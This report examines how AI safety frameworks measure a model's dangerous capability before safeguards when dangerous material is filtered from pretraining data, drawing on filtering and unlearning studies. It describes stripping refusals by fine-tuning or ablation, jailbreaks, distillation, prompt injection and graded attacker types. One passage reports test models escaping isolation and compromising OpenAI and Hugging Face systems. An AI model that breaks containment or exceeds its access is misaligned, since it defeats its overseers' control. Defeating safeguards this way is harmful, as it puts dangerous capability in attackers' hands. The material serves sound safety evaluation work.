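# Pre-mitigation capability when safeguards are built into pretraining

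## How safety frameworks separate capability from safeguards

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for dangerous abilities and what protections it will add if it finds them. The severe dangers these frameworks cover are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control or automate AI research. Under most frameworks, the developer first finds out what a model can do without safeguards, then decides which safeguards it needs. The field calls safeguards "mitigations", so what the model can do before they are added is called its pre-mitigation capability.

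Developers often add safeguards after training a model, as the term "pre-mitigation capability" implies. But they can also use data filtering, which removes texts on topics such as dangerous viruses from the data before training. The model that testers receive then already has the safeguard built in.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, proposed frameworks of this kind in 2023, and the first one appeared that September. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Frameworks began as voluntary policy, but California law now requires large developers to publish one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international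 group of experts, describes frameworks as the most detailed form of voluntary risk management in the industry, but notes that they typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk found in aviation and nuclear power. Most developers set thresholds by a model's ability instead, so their frameworks depend heavily on how they measure ability.

### The order of the steps

The developer starts with threat modelling, which means working out, usually with outside experts, who might do harm with a model and what currently stops them. For example, experts may judge that a person with a basic scientific education who wants to produce a known pathogen is held back by a lack of laboratory skill. The developer uses such scenarios to set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or security. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for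 example, sets one threshold at the point where a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered.

The developer then tests the model's capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading developers, describes several ways to do this. The least demanding is comparison. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology questions than an older one that the developer already judged safe, testing may stop there. A bottleneck assessment tests for the specific skill that experts think attackers lack. The most demanding is a simulation, in which novices attempt a safe stand-in for the core of the task, some with the model and some without, and the testers measure the difference.

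If the model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, tests whether they hold, and judges the residual risk, the risk that remains after all mitigations. If that risk is too high, the developer holds the model back. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) groups these steps into two assessments, one of capability and one of mitigations, and only a model that crosses a threshold in the first must undergo the second. A developer whose model scores below the threshold therefore avoids the requirements that would otherwise follow.

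OpenAI's handling of its Astra model followed this order. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest cyber threshold in its framework. After more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on 1 September that, given suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them, even in well-defended systems and without step-by-step human direction. This capability finding triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards.

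### Why developers measure ability on its own

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) explains why it would be unwise for a developer to test only the product that users will get, with its refusals in place. Users find jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusals, and these keep working across models even as defences improve. Some developers sell access to fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's own examples, and researchers have got around the moderation on such services. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the developer's monitoring and content filters. Anyone can run and retrain an open-weight model, because the developer has published the weights.

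Outsiders can also copy a model's capabilities without obtaining its weights. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes how an outsider can train a second model on the original's answers, which gives the second model the original's capabilities without its safeguards.

A developer can also deliberately loosen safeguards for trusted customers or switch some of them off to run a test. In July 2026, OpenAI ran models with reduced safeguards to test their full cyber abilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

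Ability and refusal can come apart a long way, as Bowen and colleagues found when they tested four models released in 2024. They estimated knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, innocuous enough that the models almost never refused them. They estimated willingness to help with 39 open-ended questions that a safety classifier had marked as unsafe. Two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, answered 70 to 75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10 to 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 and got only 45% of the chemistry right. Someone who looked at refusals alone would put o1 and Gemini in the same class, and would learn of the difference on the day a jailbreak worked. (With 39 questions the compliance figures are rough, and Bowen and colleagues offer them as an illustration.)

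### Where safeguards enter a model

Developers build a language model in stages, and each stage has a typical safeguard. The first stage is data selection, in which the developer collects a very large amount of text and discards what it does not want. The typical safeguard at this stage is data filtering, which uses keyword lists or automatic classifiers to find documents on weapons development or detailed methods of attack so that the developer can remove them.

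In pretraining, the model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next piece of text in the data that remains after filtering. Safeguards at this stage usually secure the model without changing what it learns. OpenAI, for instance, encrypts the weights of unreleased models, monitors them and restricts who can access them.

Post-training turns the pretrained text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. At this stage, developers typically add refusal training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Some researchers also try unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge the model has acquired.

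At deployment, the developer can use classifiers to catch dangerous requests and answers, and can check who the users are. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several such layers, arranged so that the model is still protected if one fails.

To measure ability apart from safeguards, testers have to remove these protections. Developers can easily remove those added at deployment by running the model without them. Refusal training takes more work to undo because it changes the weights, but it mostly changes what a model does with its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. Bowen and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning Llama 3, a family of open-weight models from Meta, to be helpful whatever the request. Refusals fell sharply, while accuracy on the multiple-choice chemistry questions held steady.

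For their own tests, developers make refusal-free variants, often called "helpful-only" or "low-refusal" models, which hardly ever decline a request on safety grounds. The Frontier Model Forum says they are used because ordinary safety training masks abilities that even attackers with few resources could reach through jailbreaks or basic fine-tuning. Developers often train a model for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, so there may be no earlier version that was finished except for its refusals. In that case, as Bowen and colleagues note, the developer has to build the variant specially. The labels are also used loosely. Meta reported cyber tests of Llama models "without guardrails", but those models still refused some requests.

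Pre-mitigation capability is hard to measure in a filtered model, one whose developer removed dangerous material from the training data, because no earlier version of the model knew that material. Checkpoints saved during pretraining are just less trained versions of the same filtered model, and removing the model's refusals doesn't restore the missing knowledge. The developer could teach the model the missing subject, but that would be new training, and the result would depend on which data they used and how much. The cleanest comparison is with a model trained in the same way on unfiltered data, but this would require an expensive second pretraining run and create the model the developer set out to avoid. With unlearning, by contrast, the developer can keep a copy of the model from before the removal.

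### What a test score can establish

Even with refusals removed, a model does not show everything it can do on the first attempt. Testers have to draw out its capabilities, a process called elicitation. They vary the prompts, let the model reason at length before it answers, connect it to tools, or train it further on the skill being tested. The Frontier Model Forum recommends matching this effort to what a relevant attacker could realistically manage, with some margin for techniques that do not exist yet.

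A test gives a lower bound on a model's ability. The ability that matters for safety is the highest score the model can reach with any elicitation method open to an attacker. Testers try only some of those methods, so apart from chance error their best score is at most that maximum. A failure may only mean that nobody found the right method, although a success proves that the model can do the task. OpenAI accordingly treats the result of a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on the abilities that may emerge in real use. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out.

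The bound applies to the skill that the test measures, which is seldom the dangerous one. Responsible testers don't ask a model to help make a real weapon, so they rely on proxy benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that stand in for the dangerous task. A well-known example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, whose chemistry part supplied the 400 questions in the study by Bowen and colleagues. A high score shows that a model has knowledge an attacker might want, but it is little evidence of whether a novice using the model would succeed in a laboratory. The *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a policy whose measures apply while a developer's models stay below set scores, acknowledges this limit of simple benchmarks and sets deliberately conservative thresholds because of it.

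Multiple-choice scores also need correcting for guessing. WMDP questions offer four answers each, so a model that knows nothing and guesses will get about 25% right. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. On that simple assumption, a score of 45% corresponds to knowing about 27% of the answers, and a score of 75% to knowing about 67%. The baseline for a filtered model is therefore 25%. A score well below that would suggest a cause other than ignorance, such as refusals or deliberate underperformance (sandbagging).

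The Frontier Model Forum suggests comparing models on general abilities such as mathematical reasoning and scientific understanding, because these usually track performance in specialised fields and so spare developers from testing every dangerous subject exhaustively. This relies on a further assumption, that the models were trained on a broadly similar mix of data. The *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* requires a developer to check that its models have not had more training on biological data than a typical language model, but filtering departs from the usual mix in the other direction. A filtered model may reason as well as its peers and still lack the facts in one field. Its general scores would then overstate the danger, and only a test in that field would show the gap.

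In the Frontier Model Forum's two-part scheme, developers apply mitigations, including data filtering, after a model crosses a capability threshold. But filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it already affects the score used to decide whether the model has crossed. If that score counts as pre-mitigation capability, a developer can use filtering to keep a model under the threshold and need no further safeguards for that danger. If the term instead means the score the model would have had without filtering, the developer has to answer for a model that it may never have trained and that no attacker could steal. This leaves open which score a safety framework should count.

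## Three meanings of "pre-mitigation capability"

"Pre-mitigation capability" has at least three meanings. It can be the capability of a model that never had safeguards, of the actual model with its refusals removed, or of whatever an attacker could make from the actual model. A tester gets about the same score under each meaning when refusal training is the only safeguard, but when the developer filters the training data, the scores can differ enough to put the model on opposite sides of a threshold.

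### OpenAI's 2023 framework

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI planned to rate its models on four dangers: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. Each danger would get two ratings, one for the risk before mitigations and one for the risk after, on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI would run the same evaluations for both ratings, on different versions of the model. It has since replaced this scheme. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability levels, with separate reports on capabilities and safeguards.

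For the pre-mitigation rating, OpenAI wanted to test the "worst known case". It would test base models, which have gone through pretraining but not post-training, with prompts written to draw out their best performance. It would also test versions fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse "without any mitigations in place". For the post-mitigation rating, it would test the model with its safeguards on and again look for the worst case, so refusing a plainly worded request wouldn't be enough.

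The two ratings had different consequences. If a model reached high risk before mitigations, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company had to harden its security against theft, because a thief could remove the safeguards. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation risk was medium or below, because customers would use it with the safeguards in place. It could develop a model further only if that risk was high or below.

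OpenAI illustrated the rules with a newly trained model that rates high for persuasion before mitigations. In the example, OpenAI holds back deployment until its safeguards bring the risk down to medium, and it secures the weights against foreign disinformation groups, which are likely to want them. In later tests, the model still rates high before mitigations but medium after them, so OpenAI releases it.

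OpenAI's list of possible mitigations included restricting deployment to trusted users, implementing refusals, and "redacting training data". If redaction is a mitigation, then a model "without any mitigations in place" must have learned from unredacted data. But OpenAI's testers would run the base model, which has already learned from the redacted data, so the test procedure doesn't match the framework's wording.

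The two fit together if OpenAI had in mind a developer who trains a model, finds it dangerous, and trains a new one on redacted data. Testers could then run both versions. A developer who filters the data before the only pretraining run has no unfiltered version to test, and the framework contains no rule for that case. An early commentary, *OpenAI preparedness framework*, called the framework underspecified and pointed out that all its evaluations were only illustrative.

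In practice, OpenAI used the label for models it could run. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that OpenAI used safety classifiers to filter harmful material, including CBRN material, out of the training data, and it calls this filtering a mitigation. OpenAI then rated GPT-4o "before mitigations" as low risk for CBRN weapons. To help measure biological risk, it trained a research version to answer dangerous questions without refusing. It randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions with help from the internet, ordinary GPT-4o, or the research version. The system card describes no version trained on the unfiltered data, so "before mitigations" meant before refusals and later safeguards, but after the filtering that OpenAI also counted as a mitigation.

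Two later reports follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* treats "o3-mini (Pre-Mitigation)" as a separate model version and rates it medium risk overall. OpenAI's *deep research system card* compares pre-mitigation and post-mitigation versions of a web research tool on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. OpenAI mitigated this attack with extra safety training and limits on which web addresses the tool could open, and it can leave out both without repeating pretraining.

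### How Bowen and colleagues define the term

Bowen and colleagues adopted the term from OpenAI's reports and tried to give it a standard meaning. They define a pre-mitigation model as one with "no safety mitigations applied, meaning it does not refuse any user queries". This equates having no mitigations with never refusing, which is correct only if refusals are the only mitigation. A model pretrained on filtered data, with its refusals removed, will try to answer every query even though the filtering is a safety mitigation.

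Bowen and colleagues add that the pre-mitigation model should ideally reflect the model's full capabilities, although better prompts or tools might still improve its performance. They describe the measurement as an estimate of the harm an adversary could cause with unrestricted access to the model. Besides removing refusals, such an adversary can retrain the model on the missing subject or connect it to a library of documents. They also define "model" broadly enough to include add-ons such as a search engine. This matters for a filtered model because a search engine may supply some of the facts that the filter removed.

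The paper's definition of a post-mitigation model mentions training methods that can teach refusals, as well as filters on the model's inputs and outputs, but not filtering of the training data. Its minimum standard is that a pre-mitigation model should fully comply with any request it is capable of helping with. A model trained on filtered data meets that standard if it doesn't refuse, because it can comply as far as its knowledge allows. The definition works well for the paper's subject, the gap between a model's knowledge and what it will tell a user. It doesn't settle how to treat a model whose knowledge the developer has changed.

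### The three readings

Each meaning of the term corresponds to a score on the same test. The meanings differ in which model the testers run and what they are allowed to do to it.

The *twin score* is the ability the model would have had if its developer had taken no safety step at any stage. To measure it, testers need an unfiltered twin that does not refuse requests. The twin is a model trained in the same way as the filtered one, but with the removed material left in. This is the literal meaning of "pre-mitigation" if filtering counts as a mitigation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) classes filtering as a "data-level mitigation" and notes that in risk management generally, measures that change the product itself are the first and most important step.

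The *refusal-free score* measures what the actual weights can do once testers have removed the refusals. It still reflects any effect of data filtering. OpenAI's research version of GPT-4o was suited to measuring this score.

The *attacker score* is the highest score that a given attacker could get from the actual model using any method in M, the set of methods available with that attacker's access, tools and ability to retrain the model. The score is defined only for a specified attacker, because M differs between attackers. A customer may have only prompts, while someone who holds the weights can also remove refusals and retrain the model. Adding a method to M cannot lower the score, since the attacker can ignore the new method.

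An attacker who holds the weights and can strip out the refusals therefore scores at least as high as the refusal-free score. A customer who has to rely on jailbreaks may score lower. The twin score isn't a worst case either, because an attacker with good specialist data could in principle train a filtered model to outperform its unfiltered twin.

The attacker score can also change while the weights stay the same. In another of OpenAI's example scenarios, staff discover a much more effective prompting technique and therefore forecast that a model still in training will reach critical risk within six months. Any attacker who learned the technique would also benefit.

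Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, use the attacker score for open-weight models. The framework is the joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese model developer. Under it, developers assess what a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights by fine-tuning, and not the model as released. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of attacker:

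- Ordinary users leave the weights alone and rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools.
- Skilled developers fine-tune or edit the model on a single server with public software.
- Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agents around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's.

With an open-weight model, a professional team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run. An ordinary user's attacker score can therefore rise to the level of whatever model the most capable attacker is willing to share.

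For closed models, Tse and colleagues accept an assessment of the system as its provider intends to deploy it, including refusals and monitoring. OpenAI's 2023 framework was stricter because it required a pre-mitigation rating even for closed models and used that rating to set the level of security.

### When refusals are the only safeguard

If a developer trains a model on unfiltered data and adds only refusal training, the unfiltered twin is the same model. The twin score and the refusal-free score are therefore the same by definition. An attacker who has the weights can also reach that score with little effort.

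In the Llama experiment by Bowen and colleagues, fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on only 55 harmful requests with detailed answers cut its refusals of dangerous open-ended chemistry questions from 80% to 8%. Scores on the multiple-choice questions changed by no more than two percentage points for any of the five models they retrained.

The agreement isn't perfect. When Bowen and colleagues scored the open-ended answers for accuracy, some retrained models did worse than the originals and one did better, though the researchers trusted these figures less. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a study of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models before and after their safeguards were removed, found that fine-tuning the safeguards away can lower answer quality. Refusal ablation, which edits out the internal pattern behind a model's refusals, did not lower it. A refusal-free variant made by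 careless fine-tuning can therefore score too low even if the developer filtered nothing.

Attackers also differ. An attacker with specialist data or good tools may get more out of the model than a standard test does, and one with a poor jailbreak may get less. But for models of this kind, the gap between the model with and without its safeguards mattered most in practice. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found that this gap widens as models get larger. The refusal-free score was a reasonable estimate of the other two, so it made little difference which of the three a framework meant by "pre-mitigation".

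### When the developer filters the data

Filtering is meant to lower the refusal-free score. It does not change the twin score, because the twin is trained on the unfiltered data. The attacker score depends on how well an attacker can replace the missing knowledge, either by retraining the model on the dangerous subject or by supplying the information during use through a search engine or documents in the prompt.

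These two routes may work very differently. Tse and colleagues regard filtering as one of the most durable defences now available against retraining, but warn that it limits only what the model knows, not its ability to use dangerous information that someone gives it. An attacker's computing budget is therefore a poor predictor of their score. Someone with modest hardware and the right documents might get further with a filtered model than someone with a large cluster and poor training data.

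Developers can usually only estimate the twin score, because they have not trained the twin. However, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that the developer of a closed model could offer a filtered version to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. The twin would then be a real model, with weights that somebody could steal. The developer would have to assess it in its own right under any of the three readings, because the twin score would be that model's own refusal-free score.

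### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer tests a filtered model on open-ended biology tasks, where guessing earns nothing and a refusal counts as a failure. The developer's framework sets the capability threshold at 50%. The testers also have an otherwise identical unfiltered model, and they try adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training that imitates a malicious user trying to raise the model's dangerous ability.

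| What the testers run | Score | What the score measures | Over the threshold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered twin without refusals | 62% | Twin score | Yes |
| Filtered model without refusals | 38% | Refusal-free score | No |
| Filtered model without refusals, after adversarial fine-tuning | 46% | Attacker score for someone who can retrain the model but has no web search | No |
| Filtered model without refusals, with web search | 54% | Attacker score for someone who can remove refusals and search the web | Yes |
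| Released product | 6% | Post-mitigation score | No |

Filtering lowered the score by 24 points, from 62% to 38%. Fine-tuning recovered 8 of those points and web search recovered 16. The refusals and other safeguards in the released product account for the remaining drop from 38% to 6%. If the developer had used refusals alone, the score without refusals would also have been 62%, and an attacker with the weights could have reached at least that. All three readings would then have put the model over the threshold.

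With filtering, the twin score puts the model over the threshold and the refusal-free score puts it under. The same would be true of any threshold above 38% and up to 62%. Whether the attacker score is over depends on the attacker's methods. An attacker who retrains the model but doesn't use search stays under, at 46%, but such an attacker is unusual, because most people who can retrain a model can also connect it to a search engine. The testers haven't tried the two methods together, so they know only that the score for an attacker who has both is at least 54%, since that attacker could skip the retraining and just use search.

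The 54% also needs to be compared with what people can do using a search engine and no model, since they might already manage many of the tasks. The sample tests in OpenAI's 2023 framework compared people who had a search engine and a GPT model with people who had only the search engine. If people without the model scored 50% on these tasks, the filtered model would add little, but if they scored 10%, it would add a great deal, even though most of the missing facts came from the web. The 54% would count the same in both cases if the threshold were a plain percentage.

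Suppose "high" risk starts at 50% under OpenAI's 2023 framework and nothing here reaches "critical". The model is then at high risk, and the developer must harden its security, if the pre-mitigation rating is the twin score or the attacker score for someone with web search. The developer has no such duty if the rating is the refusal-free score or the attacker score for someone who only retrains. Further development may continue in every case, because the framework halts it only when the risk after mitigations is critical.

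The reason for the extra security depends on which meaning of "pre-mitigation capability" is used. A thief who takes the filtered weights gets a model that scores 38%, or 54% with a search engine. A thief can steal the 62% model only if the developer has trained and kept it, as this developer has.

Deployment depends on the released product, but OpenAI's rule was to look for the worst known case after mitigations too, so a score of 6% may not be enough to clear it. If testers find a jailbreak that gets past all the refusals, the product could score 38%, which is still under the threshold. If the product comes with web search, the same jailbreak could raise the score to 54%, which is over the threshold, and the developer would have to hold the product back until it had fixed the problem.

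Under a framework with a single capability threshold, a developer who uses the refusal-free score of 38% doesn't need the refusals that keep the product's score at 6%. The threshold would allow the developer to remove them and publish the weights, and anyone who connected the model to a search engine would then have the version that scores 54%.

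## What filtering and removal do to measured capability

The developer in the invented example could test an unfiltered version of its model, so it could see that filtering had lowered the score by 24 points. Few real developers have an unfiltered version, and whether they could get one depends on how they keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. They can delete documents before training, mask single words, confine the knowledge to parts of the network that they later remove, or try to erase it from a finished model. Several research groups have gone to the expense of training models both with and without the unwanted material, and their results are the best evidence of how filtering affects scores.

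### Four ways to remove knowledge

To filter documents, a developer scores each one for dangerous content and discards those above a chosen cut-off. A pretraining set can hold hundreds of millions of documents, so O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran a keyword search first to reduce the number that needed a check requiring more computation. They used a language model to compile the keywords from 24,453 documents on risky biology. About 92% of the training documents contained too few keywords to need a second check. The rest could go to a classifier, a small model trained on expert-labelled examples to tell dangerous biology from ordinary biology. The classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. For the bulk of the training data, O'Brien and colleagues took the stricter option of removing everything the keyword search had flagged, 8.42% of the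 documents.

Dangerous facts also appear in otherwise harmless documents, where a document filter must either discard the whole text or leave the fact in. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tests filtering individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. Pretraining normally adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its error in predicting each token. Loss masking skips this adjustment for tokens that a classifier has labelled as unwanted, although the model still reads them as context for later words. Token removal also replaces them with a blank marker, so the model never reads them.

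Neither kind of filtering leaves an unfiltered version to test, so the developer would have to train a second model on the full data.

Gradient routing lets the model learn dangerous material but concentrates it in parameters the developer can identify. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) describe one form, selective gradient masking. Before training, they reserve a small share of the network's parameters for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as belonging to that subject updates only the reserved parameters. When the model trains on text labelled as safe, they switch the reserved parameters off so that it learns to work without them. Text with an uncertain label updates the whole network. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero, which removes most of what the model knew about the subject. Labelling mistakes matter less than in document filtering,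 because unlabelled text on the unwanted subject still changes mainly the reserved parameters.

Until that last step, the developer can test a model that still has knowledge of the subject. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) go further in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* and give each sensitive subject its own add-on module, which the developer can switch on or off. One of their models had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A single training run therefore produces versions with and without virology.

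The intact model is close to an unfiltered twin, but this way of training makes learning slightly less efficient. Selective gradient masking slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%. Roland and colleagues tried their method on children's stories sorted by topic. With a topic's module switched on, the model did as well on that topic as an ordinary model does after 95% of its training. A developer who used the intact model in place of the twin would probably underestimate the twin's score a little.

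Unlearning starts from a finished model, so the developer already has the version with the knowledge. A leading method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), retrains the model so that text on the unwanted subject produces random internal activity, while activity on other text stays mostly unchanged. Circuit breaking also scrambles the model's processing of the unwanted subject. But the score after unlearning may not last. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained models on ordinary Wikipedia text with no special biology content, circuit breaking quickly stopped working. The same retraining left the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology unchanged.

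### Relative reductions and the guessing floor

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on data from which a classifier had removed material on CBRN weapons. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples. Otherwise the filtered model might have scored lower simply because it had trained on less data.

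On questions from WMDP, the unfiltered model got 33.7% right and the filtered one 30.8%, each give or take 0.4 points. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose showed no significant drop. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction, although the score fell by only 2.9 points. The two figures fit together because the researchers divide the fall by the part of the unfiltered score above the 25% expected from guessing:

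(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

Corrected for guessing, these scores correspond to knowing about 12% of the answers without the filter and about 8% with it. Because the unfiltered figure is so low, small errors in the scores change the percentage reduction a lot. The reduction could be as low as 25% or as high as 41% if the true scores lay at the far ends of their margins of error.

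The unfiltered score also explains why the filtered model did so badly. Models of that size and training learned little about the subject even from the full data, and the filter removed a third of what they did learn. A tester with only the filtered model could not have known this, because a score of 30.8% could mean that the filter had lowered the score from 70% or had barely changed it from 31%.

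A developer also can't assume that a stronger model would lose a third of its above-chance score. If it did, a model that scored 75% without filtering would still score about 58% with it. That drop would be much larger in points than the one Chen and colleagues measured, but the model would still have far more knowledge than either model they tested.

Comparing the paired models also revealed a filter that didn't work. Chen and colleagues tested several classifiers on synthetic documents, and the most accurate was a large language model with written instructions on what to flag. It was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they used a smaller classifier for the full scan and added the large one as a second step. Models trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect the filter failed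 because real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. Someone who knew only that the data had been filtered and that the classifier had done well in tests would have expected the score to fall.

O'Brien and colleagues used a more capable control, an unfiltered model with 6.9 billion parameters that they trained until it scored about 50% on WMDP's biology questions. They trained filtered models of the same size and design on the same number of tokens, 550 billion.

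Even 50% may reflect less knowledge than it seems. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of these biology questions right. A model that had learned this habit and no biology would score far above the 25% expected from blind guessing, so 25% is an unreliable floor for a filtered model. The shortcut also makes a filter look weaker, because if the filtered and unfiltered models can both get 46% without any knowledge, knowledge can add at most 54 points.

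The researchers therefore built two harder tests. For one, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For the other, they measured the probability the model gave each answer on its own, so it couldn't compare the options' lengths or wording. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test. On the multiple-choice test they scored below the unfiltered control, though circuit breaking lowered the score further. Filtering did not noticeably harm the models' performance on unrelated subjects.

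A filtered model can appear to have no knowledge of a subject on one test and only reduced knowledge on another, even when both tests cover the same facts. Testers can check whether a question format detects knowledge by trying it on the unfiltered control, which they are sure has that knowledge.

### Measuring the effect in computing power

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* measures the filter's effect in computing power. Its models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They tried to remove it while keeping biology.

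They started from the unfiltered models. For each, they recorded how much computation its training had used and its loss on medical text, which is a measure of how badly it predicts that text. They plotted the two against each other on logarithmic scales and joined the points with straight lines. The resulting curve gives the computation an unfiltered model needs to reach any given loss. They then took a filtered model, looked up its medical loss on the curve, and read off how much computation an unfiltered model would have needed to do equally well. The compute slowdown is the ratio

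slowdown = C / C₀,

where C is the computation that went into the filtered model and C₀ is the amount read from the curve. For the largest model with token removal, the slowdown was over 7,000. This model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Document filtering gave a slowdown of only about 30.

Language models improve slowly with more computation, so a moderate difference in loss corresponds to a huge slowdown. A slowdown of 7,000 therefore doesn't mean that the model knows a seven-thousandth as much medicine. If every tenfold increase in computation cut the loss by 10% (an invented rate), a filtered model whose loss was 50% higher than its twin's would have a slowdown of about 7,000, and one whose loss was 17% higher would have a slowdown of about 30.

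The exact factor of 7,000 also deserves some caution. The researchers describe their models as spanning a factor of about a hundred in computation, so they seem to have extended the curve well below the smallest model they trained. The conclusion that token removal has a much larger effect than document filtering doesn't depend on the exact figure.

Loss also overstates how well loss masking works, because that method interferes directly with how a model learns to predict the labelled tokens. The researchers therefore tested their largest models on questions as well. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance, while their scores in other sciences and the humanities held up. The researchers also had another language model grade written answers to common health questions. By its grades, token filtering made the answers about ten times less correct, and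 one model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

Roland and colleagues use a similar measure, the compute ratio. It is the fraction of its training that an ordinary model had completed when it first did as well as the model under test. A ratio of 1 means that nothing has been lost, and 0 means that the model does no better than an untrained one. In their experiment with children's stories, a model that had seen no stories about deadlines scored 0.65 at predicting them, presumably because stories on other topics had taught it most of what it needed.

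A dangerous subject may overlap with permitted ones in the same way. This overlap counts toward the scores of both the filtered model and its unfiltered twin, so only the difference between the scores measures what the removed documents contributed.

### Why the gap widens in larger models

Three groups trained pairs of models at several sizes, and all found that filtering has a larger effect on larger models. The effect grew across the whole range of model sizes in the token-level experiments, and Roland and colleagues found the same growth between 50 million and 5 billion parameters.

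In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) compared several filters and trained an unfiltered control model at each of five model sizes. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Biologists use them to predict how a mutation will change a protein, and the same ability could help someone design a more dangerous virus. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the training data), and the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms (4.8%).

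The table shows the effect of removing all viral proteins, 0.88% of the data, but not their relatives. Prediction error is how badly a model guesses hidden amino acids, in units called nats. Mutation ranking is the correlation between a model's ranking of mutations and laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each figure is the filtered model's result on viral proteins minus the same-size unfiltered model's result.

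| Parameters | Change in prediction error (higher is worse) | Change in mutation ranking (lower is worse) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 million | +0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | +0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | +0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | +0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | +0.173 | −0.124 |

An increase of 0.173 nats means the largest filtered model typically gave the correct amino acid about 16% less probability than its twin. Removing the relatives of viral proteins as well added another 0.086 nats. On non-viral proteins, filtering changed the error by no more than 0.008 nats at any size. The changes in mutation ranking for the three smallest models are too small to distinguish from chance. On a third test, in which the model predicts which parts of a folded protein touch, filtering out viral proteins lowered the largest model's precision by 2.8 percentage points.

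The gap widened because the unfiltered models improved faster. From the smallest model to the largest, the unfiltered models gained 0.196 in mutation ranking on viral proteins, while the filtered models gained 0.071. On non-viral proteins, both gained about 0.23. A developer who had trained only the filtered models would have seen slow improvement on viral proteins but could not have measured the gap. Comparing a small filtered model with a small unfiltered one would not have helped much either, because the smallest pair showed no loss in mutation ranking from filtering.

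Longer training also widens the gap between filtered and unfiltered models. During the last third of training at 650 million parameters, error on viral proteins fell by 0.037 nats for the unfiltered model and by 0.010 for the model with the broadest filter. Maiwald and colleagues stopped training at 150,000 steps, less than a third of the usual length for models of this design, and expect that training longer would have increased the filter's effect.

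An average can also obscure where the loss is concentrated. In the largest model, retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the increase in prediction error among the virus families with enough test proteins to judge. The unfiltered models were best at this family, so filtering could do the most damage there. On influenza A, the error at 650 million parameters rose by only 0.008 nats, even though the filter had removed all of the virus's proteins. The unfiltered model was almost as bad at influenza, so the filter would explain little of a low score for the filtered model.

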